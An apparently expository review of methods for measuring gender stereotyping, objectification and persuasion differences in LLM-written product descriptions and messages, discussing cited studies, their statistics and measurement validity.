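Those low rates are compatible with the 90% accuracy in the eBay experiment. ChatGPT saw only a user's first name, which is a much weaker signal than "Department: Men", and most chats have nothing to do with gender. The two studies also measured different things, since a classifier will use any difference and the judge counted only harmful ones. Running the judge on the eBay pairs, with the gendered words masked, would measure stereotyping, which the classifier can't do.

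### Adding a version with no gender

Comparing two versions of a description shows a gap but not which gender label caused it. Suppose "flattering" appears in 30% of the descriptions of girls' jeans and 2% of those of boys' jeans. The model may be adding the word for girls, or it may use it for jeans in general and drop it for boys. A third version with no gender could show which. If 2% of its descriptions contain "flattering", the girls' label is adding the word, and a developer should examine how the model responds to that label. If 30% do, the model praises looks by default, and changing how it treats girls' listings would miss the problem.

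Kelly and colleagues didn't test clothing listings without a men's or women's department, because such listings wouldn't reflect real use on eBay. That is a good reason to exclude them when estimating what shoppers see, but a weaker one in an experiment on causes, where unusual inputs can still be informative. The objection applies less outside clothing, since sellers can already list some sports equipment as unisex.

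The third version wouldn't be perfectly neutral. A maxi dress with no department still suggests women's clothing, and a model might treat unlabelled work boots as men's. Entering "unisex" could add its own associations, so it would be worth testing separately from a blank field. The comparison should work best for products that don't already suggest a gender, such as sunglasses, plain hats and children's jeans.

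## Can objectifying language be counted?

The expert reviewers in the eBay study objected to descriptions with phrases like "show off your curvy silhouette" or "turn heads everywhere you go". Kelly and colleagues write that many descriptions used such language, but they don't say how many. Their swapped-gender experiment can't provide a rate either, because they picked the products by hand.

Other researchers have measured objectification in novels, student reviews of professors, and AI-generated text and images. Their methods range from grammar software to counting pixels of bare skin, and most would give wrong results for a dress listing.

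### The male gaze in 79 novels

Luo and colleagues started from the "male gaze", film theorist Laura Mulvey's term for depicting women as objects of pleasure for a male viewer. They built a measure for each of two parts of that idea, that women appear passive and that they appear as something to look at.

Agency bias relies on grammar. The agent of a clause is whoever starts the action, so Alice is the agent in both "Alice saw Bob" and "Bob was seen by Alice". Software finds the people in a text, sorts them by gender and labels each mention as an agent or not. A gender's agentivity is the share of its mentions that are agents, and

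$$\text{agency bias} = \frac{\text{male agentivity}}{\text{female agentivity}} - 1$$

In a sample story, Alice is the agent in both of her mentions and Bob in one of his three. Dividing his share by hers and subtracting 1 gives a score of (1/3) ÷ (2/2) − 1, or −0.67. The score is negative because Bob is more passive than Alice. A positive score means that women are more passive than men.

Appearance bias relies on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. Luo and colleagues took about 1,000 words to do with appearance. For each word $a$, they calculated $s(a)$, its similarity to female words minus its similarity to male words. They did this before and after training the embeddings further on a novel, and took the change:

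$$\text{appearance bias} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\, s_{\text{after}}(a)}{\operatorname{sd}\, s_{\text{after}}(a)} - \frac{\operatorname{mean}\, s_{\text{before}}(a)}{\operatorname{sd}\, s_{\text{before}}(a)}$$

Subtracting the earlier score removes associations that the embeddings had already picked up from Wikipedia and news articles.

Across 79 popular novels, mostly published between 1840 and 1940, the average bias was 0.067 for agency and 0.176 for appearance. Novels by men and novels with a male first-person narrator were significantly biased on both measures, while those by women or with a female narrator were not.

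The appearance scores don't show that the women's novels objectified women less. The average appearance bias was higher for female authors (0.185) than for male ones (0.164). This result wasn't significant because there were only 23 novels by women, and a few outliers pulled up their average while most of the others scored below zero.

The two measures were also only weakly correlated (0.104). A novel can portray women as passive without dwelling on their looks, and vice versa. Reporting the two scores separately therefore makes more sense than combining them into a single objectification score.

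### Comments on professors' looks

In *Detecting Objectifying Language in Online Professor Reviews*, Waller and Gorman (2020) worked with much shorter texts. Students review their teachers anonymously on RateMyProfessors.com, and until June 2018 they could also rate them as "hot". Waller and Gorman counted a review as objectifying if it commented on a professor's physical appearance, demeanor, clothing or resemblance to someone, whether as a compliment or an insult.

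They labelled 4,050 reviews and needed rules for the borderline ones. Wanting to marry the professor counted, but calling him a "math god" didn't. Having "the cutest accent" counted, while an accent that was hard to understand didn't. A second person labelled some of the reviews using the same rules, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

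Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Waller and Gorman then trained two classifiers. One processes a review word by word, using each word's part of speech, its neighbours, its capitalization and whether it appears in a dictionary of attractiveness words. The other processes the review as a whole, including its word pairs, formality and emoticons. On reviews held back during development, the whole-review classifier reached an F1 of 0.90. Without any of its special features, the score fell to 0.27. Restoring two of them, matches with the dictionary and mentions of an accent, brought it back to 0.90, so the dictionary accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

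On a fresh set of reviews, the same classifier's F1 was 0.30, with a precision of 44% and a recall of 23%. The new test was deliberately hard, since the two classifiers disagreed on half of its 600 reviews. But the development data was also unusually easy, because Waller and Gorman had oversampled professors whom students rated as hot.

Objectifying comments are rare in ordinary reviews. An earlier study found remarks on attractiveness in only 3.6% of 788 ratings. At that rate, 1,000 reviews would include 36 objectifying ones. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged just 5% of the rest would find about 32 and raise about 48 false alarms, so its precision would be only 40%.

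Students also found many ways to comment on looks without using an obvious word. The whole-review classifier missed a review by a student who "didn't mind looking at him for 1 hour 25 mins", and another that praised an instructor in suits. Both classifiers flagged a review that ended "Hot daughter", though that comment wasn't about the professor.

When Waller and Gorman kept only the reviews on which both classifiers agreed, precision rose to 72% and recall to 100%. However, this meant discarding about 14,000 disputed reviews, more than the 8,573 that both classifiers had flagged. When they counted the disputed reviews as harmless instead, recall was 44%.

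Even the perfect recall is uncertain, because it rests on a sample of 150 of the 336,242 reviews that neither classifier flagged. None of the 150 was objectifying, but the true rate among unflagged reviews could still be about 2%, or some 6,700 reviews. The classifiers correctly found only about 6,200 objectifying reviews, so their recall could have been below 50%.

### Newer measures for stories, speech and images

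*Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories, cites Lucy and Bamman's earlier finding that GPT-3's stories described feminine characters mainly by their appearance. More recent studies have tended to measure something related to objectification, or objectification in another medium.

In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories, changing only whether the listener was a daughter or a son. Across 62,711 stories, agency words were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons, and communion words (those about warmth and relationships) were 6.7% less frequent. Like a product description, a bedtime story is written for a particular recipient. But a story with fewer agency words doesn't necessarily objectify anyone, and the study didn't count words about looks.

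Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Your Mind*, measured focus on looks in models that continue a spoken sentence. An LLM judge rated the transcripts without being told the speaker's gender. On the appearance scale, 1 meant a strong focus on looks, the body or sexualization, and 5 meant no undue focus. The speaker's gender had no significant effect on this rating.

That is weak evidence that the models treat men and women alike. Two of the four systems produced the same voice whatever recording they received, and some of the continuations made little sense. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues also don't report comparing the judge's appearance ratings with human ones, and a judge that gave every text a 5 would have produced the same result.

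The clearest gender gap comes from images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which are programs that score generated images for quality. When images were adjusted to score higher on one of these models, PickScore, the share that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Exposed skin, as a share of the visible person, also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

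PickScore learned from people's choices between images, so this result is a warning for any marketplace that trains its descriptions on clicks. The study's design is also worth copying because Abdel Magid and colleagues compared each image with its own earlier version, so an image that showed a lot of skin from the start didn't count as a change.

Comparing genders can miss sexualization altogether. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), negatively worded prompts produced images rated higher for sexual content, regardless of the subject's gender.

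### What happens when the text is a listing

The grammatical test is the first to fail, because it needs the text to mention a man or a woman, and a listing usually has only "you". A researcher could take the gender from the department field, but the results would still be misleading. In "show off your curvy silhouette", the buyer does the showing off, so a strict grammatical test would treat her as active. In "this dress will show off your curves", the dress is the agent. The two sentences would get different scores even though they describe the same benefit.

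Lists of appearance words have a different problem, because many of those words name the merchandise in a clothing listing. Luo and colleagues' list includes "dress", "belt" and "purse", so women's listings would score high simply because eBay's women's department sells dresses.

Waller and Gorman's lists would do no better. They include "stunning", so they would flag the "stunning silver-tone peacock necklace pendant" in eBay's annotation guidelines. But none of the words Waller and Gorman print appears in "show off your curvy silhouette".

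Researchers can also derive a list from labelled texts. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, tried this with 336 women's accounts of verbal aggression, some real and some invented, rated for objectification. They deliberately trained a model until it had memorized the ratings, then extracted the words that most influenced its predictions. For the highly rated stories, these included sexual insults and "skirt", but also "pizza" and "sweatshirt". With so few stories, a word can make the list just because it appears in one or two of them. The word "skirt" may also help identify objectification in an account of harassment, but on eBay it usually just names the product being sold.

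A word list that works for women's listings may also miss comments on men's bodies. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports that literary texts give male and female characters physical attributes that people associate more with the character's own gender. If product descriptions follow the same pattern, searching for "curves" and "flattering" would find little in men's listings, even if they were full of praise for broad shoulders.

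The method that carries over best to product descriptions is to have a person or an LLM judge read each phrase in context. The question they are asked must be one that different readers will answer the same way.

### Four phrases and two coders

Asking readers directly whether a text is sexist doesn't work very well. Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026), in *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes*, used 3,984 memes, each labelled by six annotators. Agreement on whether a meme was sexist was low (kappa = 0.28), and it was lower still for finer distinctions. The dataset did label objectification separately from stereotyping, and the objectification label applied to about 22% of the sexist memes. In the sexism data analysed in *Explaining Matters* (2025), three annotators often chose three different labels for subtle categories such as condescending explanations.

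Memes are harder to interpret than reviews, and six people have more chances to disagree than two. But part of the gap between 0.28 and Waller and Gorman's 0.80 probably comes from the question annotators were asked, because deciding whether a meme is sexist takes more judgment than the mostly factual question of whether a review mentions someone's looks.

A coding scheme for listings could therefore ask four narrow questions about each phrase:

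1. Is it about the wearer's body, and not just the product?
2. Does it imply that someone is looking?
3. Is attracting attention the promised benefit?
4. Would the version for the other gender say it too?

The table shows how two hypothetical, careful coders might apply the first three to phrases that Kelly and colleagues quote. Coder A keeps to the literal wording, and coder B considers what the phrase suggests to a buyer.

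| Phrase | Body? (A / B) | Onlooker? (A / B) | Attention? (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a traditional silhouette" (men's sneakers) | No / No | No / No | No / No |
| "a flattering fit" (maxi dress) | No / **Yes** | No / **Yes** | No / No |
| "stunning floral pattern that is sure to turn heads" (same dress) | No / **Yes** | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| "this dress will show off your curves" | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |

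The sneakers and curves examples are easy to code, but the coders disagree about "a flattering fit." Coder A says that fit is a property of the dress, like its length. Coder B replies that a dress can only flatter someone who is wearing it, and that somebody has to see it, even if that is only the buyer in a mirror.

Counting only other people as onlookers would resolve some of the disagreement, but it would leave out self-objectification. Also counting wearers who look at themselves in the mirror would include it, along with nearly every listing that says a garment looks good. Either rule would improve agreement, but they would measure different things.

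The coders disagree about what "turn heads" implies people will look at. Coder A reads the sentence literally and says the pattern. Coder B doubts that strangers would turn to look at a print and thinks they would probably be looking at the wearer.

The coders agree on 9 of their 12 answers, or 75%. Coder A said yes five times and coder B eight times, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 47%. Kappa is then

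$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.47}{1 - 0.47} \approx 0.53$$

Four phrases are far too few to estimate agreement, but they show how much the count depends on the rule for combining answers. Coder A finds one objectifying phrase if the rule requires three yeses, while coder B finds three if a single yes is enough. The rate for the same text could be 25% or 75%, so it would be better to publish a separate rate for each question.

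The fourth question isn't in the table because coders would have to guess the answer. One coder might imagine a men's party shirt, for which "sure to turn heads" sounds natural, and the other a plain work shirt. Generating descriptions for both genders, as in the swapped-gender experiment, would replace the guess with the percentage of each gender's descriptions that use such phrases.

This question also differs from the other three in testing for a stereotype rather than for objectification. Keeping its answers separate from theirs would distinguish the two, which the eBay study merged.

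A first estimate wouldn't take an unreasonable amount of reading. Suppose that 5% of women's clothing descriptions mention the wearer's body. To estimate that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}800$$

descriptions. Kelly and colleagues had 2,649 from GPT-3.5 alone. At one minute each, a coder could read 1,800 of them in 30 hours.

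## Do models use different persuasion for men and women?

A model might use stronger sales language for one gender than for the other, which Kelly and colleagues call a persuasion disparity. Both of the eBay models they studied included calls to buy somewhat more often in men's listings than in women's. Tests with personal messages and climate appeals have found a difference in tone, where models tend to write more warmly to women and more directly or confidently to men.

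### "Order today"

Kelly and colleagues measured persuasion by searching for 13 calls to action, phrases that tell the shopper to buy, such as "order now", "buy this" and "don't miss out". GPT-3.5 used these phrases in 27.0% of descriptions of men's products and 21.5% of descriptions of women's. The internal model's rates were 24.2% for men's products and 21.3% for women's.

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the GPT-3.5 gap (z = 4.63). If the internal model's true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 2.4% of the time (p = 0.024). The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from each gap and its z score, run from about 3 to 8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and from 0.4 to 5.4 for the internal model. The measured gap is smaller for the internal model, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

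None of the four expert reviewers reported that men's descriptions contained more calls to action, but the difference would have been hard to notice. Someone who reads 15 men's and 15 women's descriptions from GPT-3.5 should expect about four calls to action in the men's and three in the women's.

The bigger problem is that the products weren't paired, so the mix of products could explain part of the gap. Suppose GPT-3.5 adds a call to action to 35% of sportswear descriptions and 20% of all others, regardless of gender. To produce the published rates, sportswear would then have to make up 47% of the men's products and 10% of the women's. An imbalance that large seems unlikely, but differences in price, condition or the amount of detail sellers enter could add to the effect of a smaller one.

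Kelly and colleagues could check whether the gap remains when the product is held constant by searching the paired descriptions from their swapped-gender experiment for the 13 phrases, but they don't report doing this. With about 12,500 descriptions per gender from each model, even a two-point gap would be detectable, at least for those products.

The list also covers only direct instructions to buy. The search would miss other instructions to the shopper, such as "treat yourself", "make it yours", or "Add a touch of elegance to your jewelry collection", which opens the description of a peacock necklace in the annotation guidelines. If a model ended women's descriptions with "treat yourself" and men's with "order today", it would appear to be selling harder to men when it was only using different words.

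### Selling harder and selling differently

The amount of persuasion in a text is how often or how strongly it pushes the reader. The style is the kind of appeal it uses, such as logic, flattery or urgency. A developer could close a gap in amount between descriptions for men and women by having the model end every description the same way, but this wouldn't change the rest of the text, where most differences in style would be.

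Slogans show the difference clearly because they are almost entirely persuasion. Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, asked ChatGPT for slogans for a savings product, changing only the target group. One slogan for men was "Savings made easy, man-style!" and one for women was "Savings made beautiful. Empowering women, one dollar at a time!" Neither is clearly more forceful, but the slogan for men promises ease, while the one for women promises beauty and empowerment.

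These are single examples from sets of about 100, and the published figures don't show how typical they are. In all four word categories that Yilmaz and Ashqar counted, the score for women is four times the score for men, and the scores for men and nonbinary people are identical. Real word counts would almost never produce that pattern, so the table probably contains a calculation error.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had three models advertise news articles to women, men, younger adults or older adults. They noticed that the models sometimes changed the tone, added themes that weren't in the article, or picked out different details from it. For example, an ad for an article about hiking might emphasize endurance for men and scenery for women.

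The difference between adding a theme and choosing a detail matters for listings. A model that recommends women's sunglasses for "running errands" has added a theme, unless the seller mentioned errands. If it leads with the sunglasses' colour for women and their polarized lenses for men, it has only chosen among details the seller entered. El Fraihi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the ads from 1 to 5. Those that chose details scored 3.77 for faithfulness to the article, against 3.26 for those that added themes. Their scores for persuasiveness were nearly the same, at 2.90 and 2.98. If human readers agreed, a marketplace would lose little by telling its model to stick to what the seller entered. (The live tests on Facebook's parent company's platforms, which measured engagement, are a separate matter.)

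### Writing to a brother or a sister

The most detailed test of style is in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 300 requests, half for personal messages, such as asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and half for political arguments, such as one for lowering the voting age to 16. They then turned each request into a pair of prompts by adding "female" or "male" to the recipient or audience.

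Thirteen models answered both versions in two or three sentences. They included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, along with several versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen.

GPT-4o then compared the two answers in 19 categories of persuasive language. Some are old, such as Aristotle's appeals to logic and emotion. Others come from social psychology, including agentic language (achievement and independence) and communal language (relationships and care). Others describe tone, such as direct, polite and affectionate. GPT-4o scored each category from −3 (much more in text B) to 3 (much more in text A).

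An LLM judge may favour whichever text comes first, so GPT-4o scored every pair twice, with the order swapped. If $\epsilon_a$ is the score with the woman's text first and $\epsilon_b$ is the score with the man's text first, the final score is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon_a - \epsilon_b}{2}$$

Suppose GPT-4o finds the woman's text more affectionate by 2 points when it comes first and by 1 point when it comes second. The two scores are 2 and −1, so the final score is 1.5. If GPT-4o instead gave 1 point to whichever text came first, the final score would be 0.

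All 13 models showed gender differences, mostly along the same lines. Texts for women were more affectionate, polite, emotional and communal, while texts for men were more direct, logical, agentic and focused on getting something done. In messages asking a sibling to learn a language, Llama 3.3 wrote to the brother that this could be "a game-changer for our careers" and to the sister that they could "spend quality time together".

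The political arguments could be much cruder. One argument against a carbon tax included the line "As a woman, you understand the importance of budgeting" in the version for women, and a warning about job losses in male-dominated industries in the version for men. Gendered words appeared in 98% of the political arguments Llama 3.3 wrote for women and 73% of those it wrote for men. In the personal messages, the shares were only 11% and 13%, so the tone usually changed without any mention of gender, and a list of gendered words would miss most of these changes.

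The pattern wasn't limited to English. GPT-5 mini showed broadly the same differences when it answered in 15 other languages, though their size varied.

### Comparing the models

To compare models, Pauli and colleagues averaged the scores in each category and added up the sizes of the averages, ignoring their direction:

$$G = \sum_{j=1}^{19} |D_j|$$

Here $D_j$ is a model's average score in category $j$, and $G$ is its total gender gap. In the personal messages, GPT-5 had a significantly larger gap than GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company. The average length of a model's answers was only weakly correlated with its gap (0.115 across the 13 models), even though longer answers leave more room for differences.

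The total is useful for ranking models, but its size is hard to interpret. Affectionate, communal, relational and friendly language overlap a lot, so one warm sentence can raise several of the 19 scores. Chance also adds to the total, because random differences don't cancel out when their direction is ignored. With 150 pairs and scores that typically vary by one point, a model that ignored gender would still have a total of about 1.2.

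The total also doesn't measure the amount of persuasion. A model that used twice as much emotion for women and twice as much logic for men would have a large gap, even if both texts were equally persuasive.

Refusal rates did differ by gender, however. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many of the political requests that Pauli and colleagues left them out of that comparison. All three refused more often when the audience was female. GPT-5 refused 84.7% of requests aimed at women and 69.3% of those aimed at men, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. The gap probably reflects caution about political targeting, which a listing for jeans wouldn't trigger.

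### Do people see the difference too?

If GPT-4o is biased by the same stereotypes it is used to measure, its scores could show differences that aren't in the texts. It could, for instance, rate any text containing "woman" as warmer. Pauli and colleagues tested this by replacing gendered words with neutral ones and having GPT-4o score the texts again. The 19 categories stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the old and new category averages for both messages and arguments (1 would mean an identical order). When Qwen 2.5 replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation was 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments.

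Seven volunteers who didn't know the hypothesis also compared the messages, and 11 paid workers compared the arguments. The order of the texts in each pair was random, but gendered words in the arguments often revealed whether they were written for a woman or a man. Readers chose which text was warmer or more emotional and which was more practical or direct, instead of scoring 19 categories. They chose the texts written for women as warmer and those written for men as more practical significantly more often than the reverse.

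But the readers often disagreed about individual pairs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as low as 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. (The published range ends at 20.2, which is impossible and presumably a misprint for 0.20.) So if the difference is a harm, it is a distributional one, meaning that it appears in the average of 150 messages even though a reader can't reliably spot it in one.

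All these checks used texts from Llama 3.3. They make the general pattern more believable, since the other models showed it too. But they don't directly support the finding that GPT-5's gap is larger than GPT-4.1's. That comparison depends only on GPT-4o's scores.

### An index of agency, certainty and commands

Islam tried to measure persuasion with a single number. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote 1,320 messages of about 50 words, encouraging people to support either clean energy or fossil fuels. The prompts specified the audience's gender, age and US region, and a theme such as patriotism or health. For each message, Islam calculated

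$$\text{PBI} = \frac{H-L}{H+L} + \frac{C-U}{C+U} + 0.1 \times I$$

PBI stands for Persuasion Bias Index. $H$ and $L$ count verbs that suggest high and low agency, $C$ counts words that express certainty, such as "will" and "must", $U$ counts hedges, such as "might" and "could", and $I$ counts imperatives.

The average index was higher for men in all three models, though the difference wasn't significant for Mistral. The published components don't seem to add up to the index. GPT-4o's messages to women averaged 0.42 for agency, −0.19 for certainty and 2.35 for imperatives, which add up to 2.58, but the published index is 0.33.

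They do add up after two adjustments. The figure for imperatives is the raw count, so it has to be multiplied by 0.1. The agency average covers only messages that contain a scored verb, and the others count as zero in the index. Of GPT-4o's 440 messages, 298 had an agency score. Assuming that half of those were for women, the sum becomes

$$0.4228 \times \frac{149}{220} - 0.1864 + 0.1 \times 2.3455 = 0.3345$$

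which matches the published value exactly. The same method works for the other models and makes it possible to see where each gap comes from. In this table, positive numbers mean a higher score for men.

| Model | Agency | Certainty | Imperatives | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.120 | 0.123 | −0.015 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.009 | 0.141 | −0.007 | 0.125 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | −0.039 | 0.123 | −0.020 | 0.063 |

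Certainty accounts for about half of the gap in GPT-4o and more than all of the gap in the other two models. It is the only component that differed significantly in all three. Only GPT-4o showed higher agency for men. Llama's agency average is based on only 70 of its 440 messages.

The overall result depends on the weight given to imperatives, which Islam set at 0.1 to keep them from dominating the index. If the weight were above about 0.42, Mistral would score higher for women. The three separate component scores, which Islam also reports, are therefore more informative than the index.

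### When "can" counts as a hedge

The certainty result is the most consistent of the three, but it may not reflect how certain the messages sound. Islam counts "can" as a hedge, along with "might" and "perhaps". One message to women in the Southeast urges them to lead the nation in clean energy and adds, "Together, we can power our homes and careers with sunshine and wind." It received the lowest possible certainty score, although it doesn't sound hesitant.

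"Together, we can" is closer to what Pauli and colleagues call communal language. If models use such phrases more often when writing to women, the index will score those messages as less certain rather than more communal. Counting "can" separately would show how much of the gap it explains. The word counts have other oddities. The question "Shall we?" raises one message's certainty score, and the highlighted examples suggest that the program treated the nouns "storms", "waves" and "trips" as high-agency verbs.

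### Who gets more commands?

Islam found slightly more imperatives in messages for women than in messages for men in all three models, the opposite of what the eBay result would lead us to expect. The difference was significant only for Mistral (p = 0.033), which used 2.30 imperatives per message for women and 2.10 for men, or about one extra imperative in every five messages.

This is weak evidence of a real difference, because Islam made nine comparisons of components and one of them could easily reach p = 0.033 by chance. But it doesn't support the idea that models generally give men more commands.

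Both results may be right, because they count different things. Islam's program counts every imperative, including "Embrace action" and "Join us", while the eBay list counts only pressure to buy. A women's listing could open with "Add a touch of elegance" and end without a call to action, while a men's listing could have no imperative until a call to action at the end. Both would have the same number of imperatives, but only the men's listing would add to the eBay count.

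Pauli and colleagues' results fit the eBay gap a little better, since "order today" is direct and models were more direct with men. But "don't miss out" is closer to their scarcity category, which covers urgency and limited-time offers, and they don't list scarcity among the categories that leaned consistently toward either gender. A better comparison would count every imperative in the paired eBay descriptions and record separately which ones tell the shopper to buy.

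Islam also concludes that context makes gender differences larger, which would be worrying for listings because sellers often provide a lot of detail. But this remains untested for persuasion. Islam calculated the index only for the messages with a theme and region. A simpler condition without that context had just 48 messages, which Islam reasonably considered too few to score for persuasion, so there is nothing to compare the longer prompts with.

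### From a message to a listing

The prompts in these studies probably produce a larger gender gap than a product listing would. Pauli and colleagues told the models to act as a skilled rhetorician who "knows how to persuade different target groups", which invites them to tailor the text. Islam named the audience's gender in the prompts and asked the model to encourage that audience to do something. In an eBay listing, "Department: Women" describes the garment. The buyer might be a man looking for a present, and nobody has asked the model to persuade women in particular.

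The relationship between writer and reader also differs. Many of the personal messages were for siblings, partners and friends, where affection is natural. A product description addresses a stranger and must spend much of its length on the product, so it has less room for warmth. Climate appeals also address strangers, but they ask people to support a cause. Islam warns that the size and form of the bias may differ in consumer advertising.

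There is still good reason to expect some of the pattern in listings, because it appeared in many models and two quite different kinds of request, often without the model mentioning gender. The eBay descriptions of the children's jeans, which used "adventure" and "toughest" for boys, also seem to fit the agentic style that models used for men.

The descriptions of girls' jeans fit the 19 categories less well, because the words that distinguished them included "flattering" and "silhouette", and no category covers looks. Communal language, which is about caring for others, was the strongest stereotype of women in the messages, but a listing can leave it out and still stereotype women by promising that people will admire them. Anyone who applies these methods to product descriptions should add a category for appeals to appearance, and ask readers separately which description pushes harder for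 a sale.

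## Why is it hard to turn expert findings into measures that hold across production models?

An expert can explain what is wrong with a single product description, but a company needs a number to tell whether its next model is better. Turning the expert's explanation into a number takes several decisions, and each one loses part of what the expert meant. A measure that was roughly accurate for one model can also be badly wrong for the next.

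### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have worked on this problem for decades because they can't directly observe most of what they study. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers have to infer from things like income. The inference can be wrong, since a wealthy artist with a low income would rank too low.

Jacobs and Wallach separate reliability, which means getting the same result when nothing has changed, from validity, which means capturing the intended concept. In one example they mention, a statistical model rated an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A score that unstable can hardly measure how well he teaches. But a reliable measure can still be invalid, since a phrase list gives the same count every time it runs on the same text, even if the phrases are badly chosen.

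They also argue that many disputes about measures are really disputes about concepts. Blum and Beeghly could report different amounts of stereotyping in the same 10,000 descriptions because only Blum requires a stereotype to be false or misleading, and more data wouldn't resolve that difference.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four levels:

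- the background concept: everything that people mean by a term
- the systematized concept: an explicit definition, which says what observable things count and how to combine them
- the instruments: the procedures that do the counting, such as annotation guidelines or a classifier
- the measurements: the numbers that come out

They complain that AI researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, define stereotypes only loosely, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization counts as one.

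### What happens to the size 4 remark

An eBay expert objected to a description that called a size 4 dress "a great fit for most", writing that it isn't one and that the line "could create feelings of exclusion for anyone who is not a size 4".

The remark contains two complaints, that the claim is false and that it may hurt people. Both draw on a broad background concept, which includes everything people might mean by treating some bodies as normal and others as exceptions.

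Kelly and colleagues turned this into a category for text implying that a garment fits nearly everyone or that some bodies are the normal ones. The definition doesn't require that readers felt hurt, because their feelings can't be determined from the text. It also doesn't require the claim to be false, so describing a stretchy hat as fitting most people would count even if the hat does fit most people.

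The measure is a list of 28 phrases, and it misses the description that the expert objected to. Adding "fit for most" would catch that description, but adding the similar "fits most" would wrongly flag hats and scarves, which sellers often label "one size fits most".

The final number is the share of clothing descriptions with at least one listed phrase. "All shapes and sizes" counts as much as "regular sized women", and a description with both phrases counts once. In their example, a measure of text that demeans social groups, Wallach and colleagues add up every occurrence instead. That would count both phrases, but it still wouldn't show that one is worse than the other.

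A more explicit definition would preserve more of the remark. It could count any description that claims a garment fits more people than its stated size does. A coder would need to find a claim about who the garment fits and compare it with the size field. This rule would flag the size 4 dress but not the stretchy hat. It doesn't cover the phrase "regular sized women", which would be objectionable in any size and so needs its own rule. Measuring the hurt would require a separate study of readers.

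Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence for validity, some of which would be easy to collect here. One is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same concept, which a researcher could check by having people code a few hundred of the same texts. Another is whether the measure is picking up something else, such as length. Longer descriptions have more room for stock phrases, so a wordier model could score worse for that reason alone. Reporting the rate per 1,000 words as well as per description would reveal this.

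A valid measure should also predict related outcomes outside the text. If buyers believe listings that say a size 4 fits most people, those listings should lead to more returns and complaints about fit. eBay could check its own records for this pattern, which would show that the phrases mislead buyers, but not that they make anyone feel excluded.

### Lists, classifiers, judges and people

A researcher with a clear definition still has to choose an instrument. The table compares four kinds, using 50,000 descriptions as the workload.

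| Instrument | Precision | Recall | Cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | High, if someone checks each phrase | Unknown until someone reads unflagged texts | Seconds of computing | Same result on the same text |
| Trained classifier | Good on text like its training data | Good on text like its training data | Cheap to run, but needs many labelled examples | Same result on the same text, but can fail on new kinds of text |
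| LLM judge | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Hours of computing | Can change with the prompt, typos or the judge's version |
| Human coders | High for narrow questions | High for narrow questions | About 830 hours at a minute each | Varies between people |

The entry on classifiers reflects the trouble Waller and Gorman had with new professor reviews. The entry on people reflects that coders agreed much more about those reviews than about sexist memes.

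LLM judges are the hardest to rate because the evidence on them varies so much. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a judge running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 agreed with a human annotator on 98.8% of 720 cases. It chose among only three labels (equal, privileged and marginalized). The annotator was one of the researchers and knew the study's hypotheses, but not the judge's answers.

Agreement is lower for subtler questions. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, found only moderate agreement between an LLM judge and the majority of its human annotators. When the annotators reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, now seeing its label and reasons, they often found its label acceptable. They may have missed something that the judge's reasons pointed out, or the reasons may just have been convincing. *DyMT-ESB* sensibly doesn't count these second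 answers as agreement.

Two automatic methods can disagree as well. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) ran an LLM judge alongside a separate bias detector in a study of machine translation. The judge confirmed only 49% of the cases the detector flagged, and 61% of those about gender. At least one of the two is therefore often wrong, but these figures don't show which. The judge also took over half an hour to process 1,902 samples. At that pace, 50,000 descriptions would take more than 13 hours, which is slow for software but about 60 times faster than a person.

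A judge's verdicts can also change for irrelevant reasons. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested this with 3,822 short passages, each a model's answer to a loaded question about two people. In one, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. The judge had to decide whether the answer picked one of the two people or neither. Ryu and colleagues then put typos into roughly 30% of the words and had the judge decide again.

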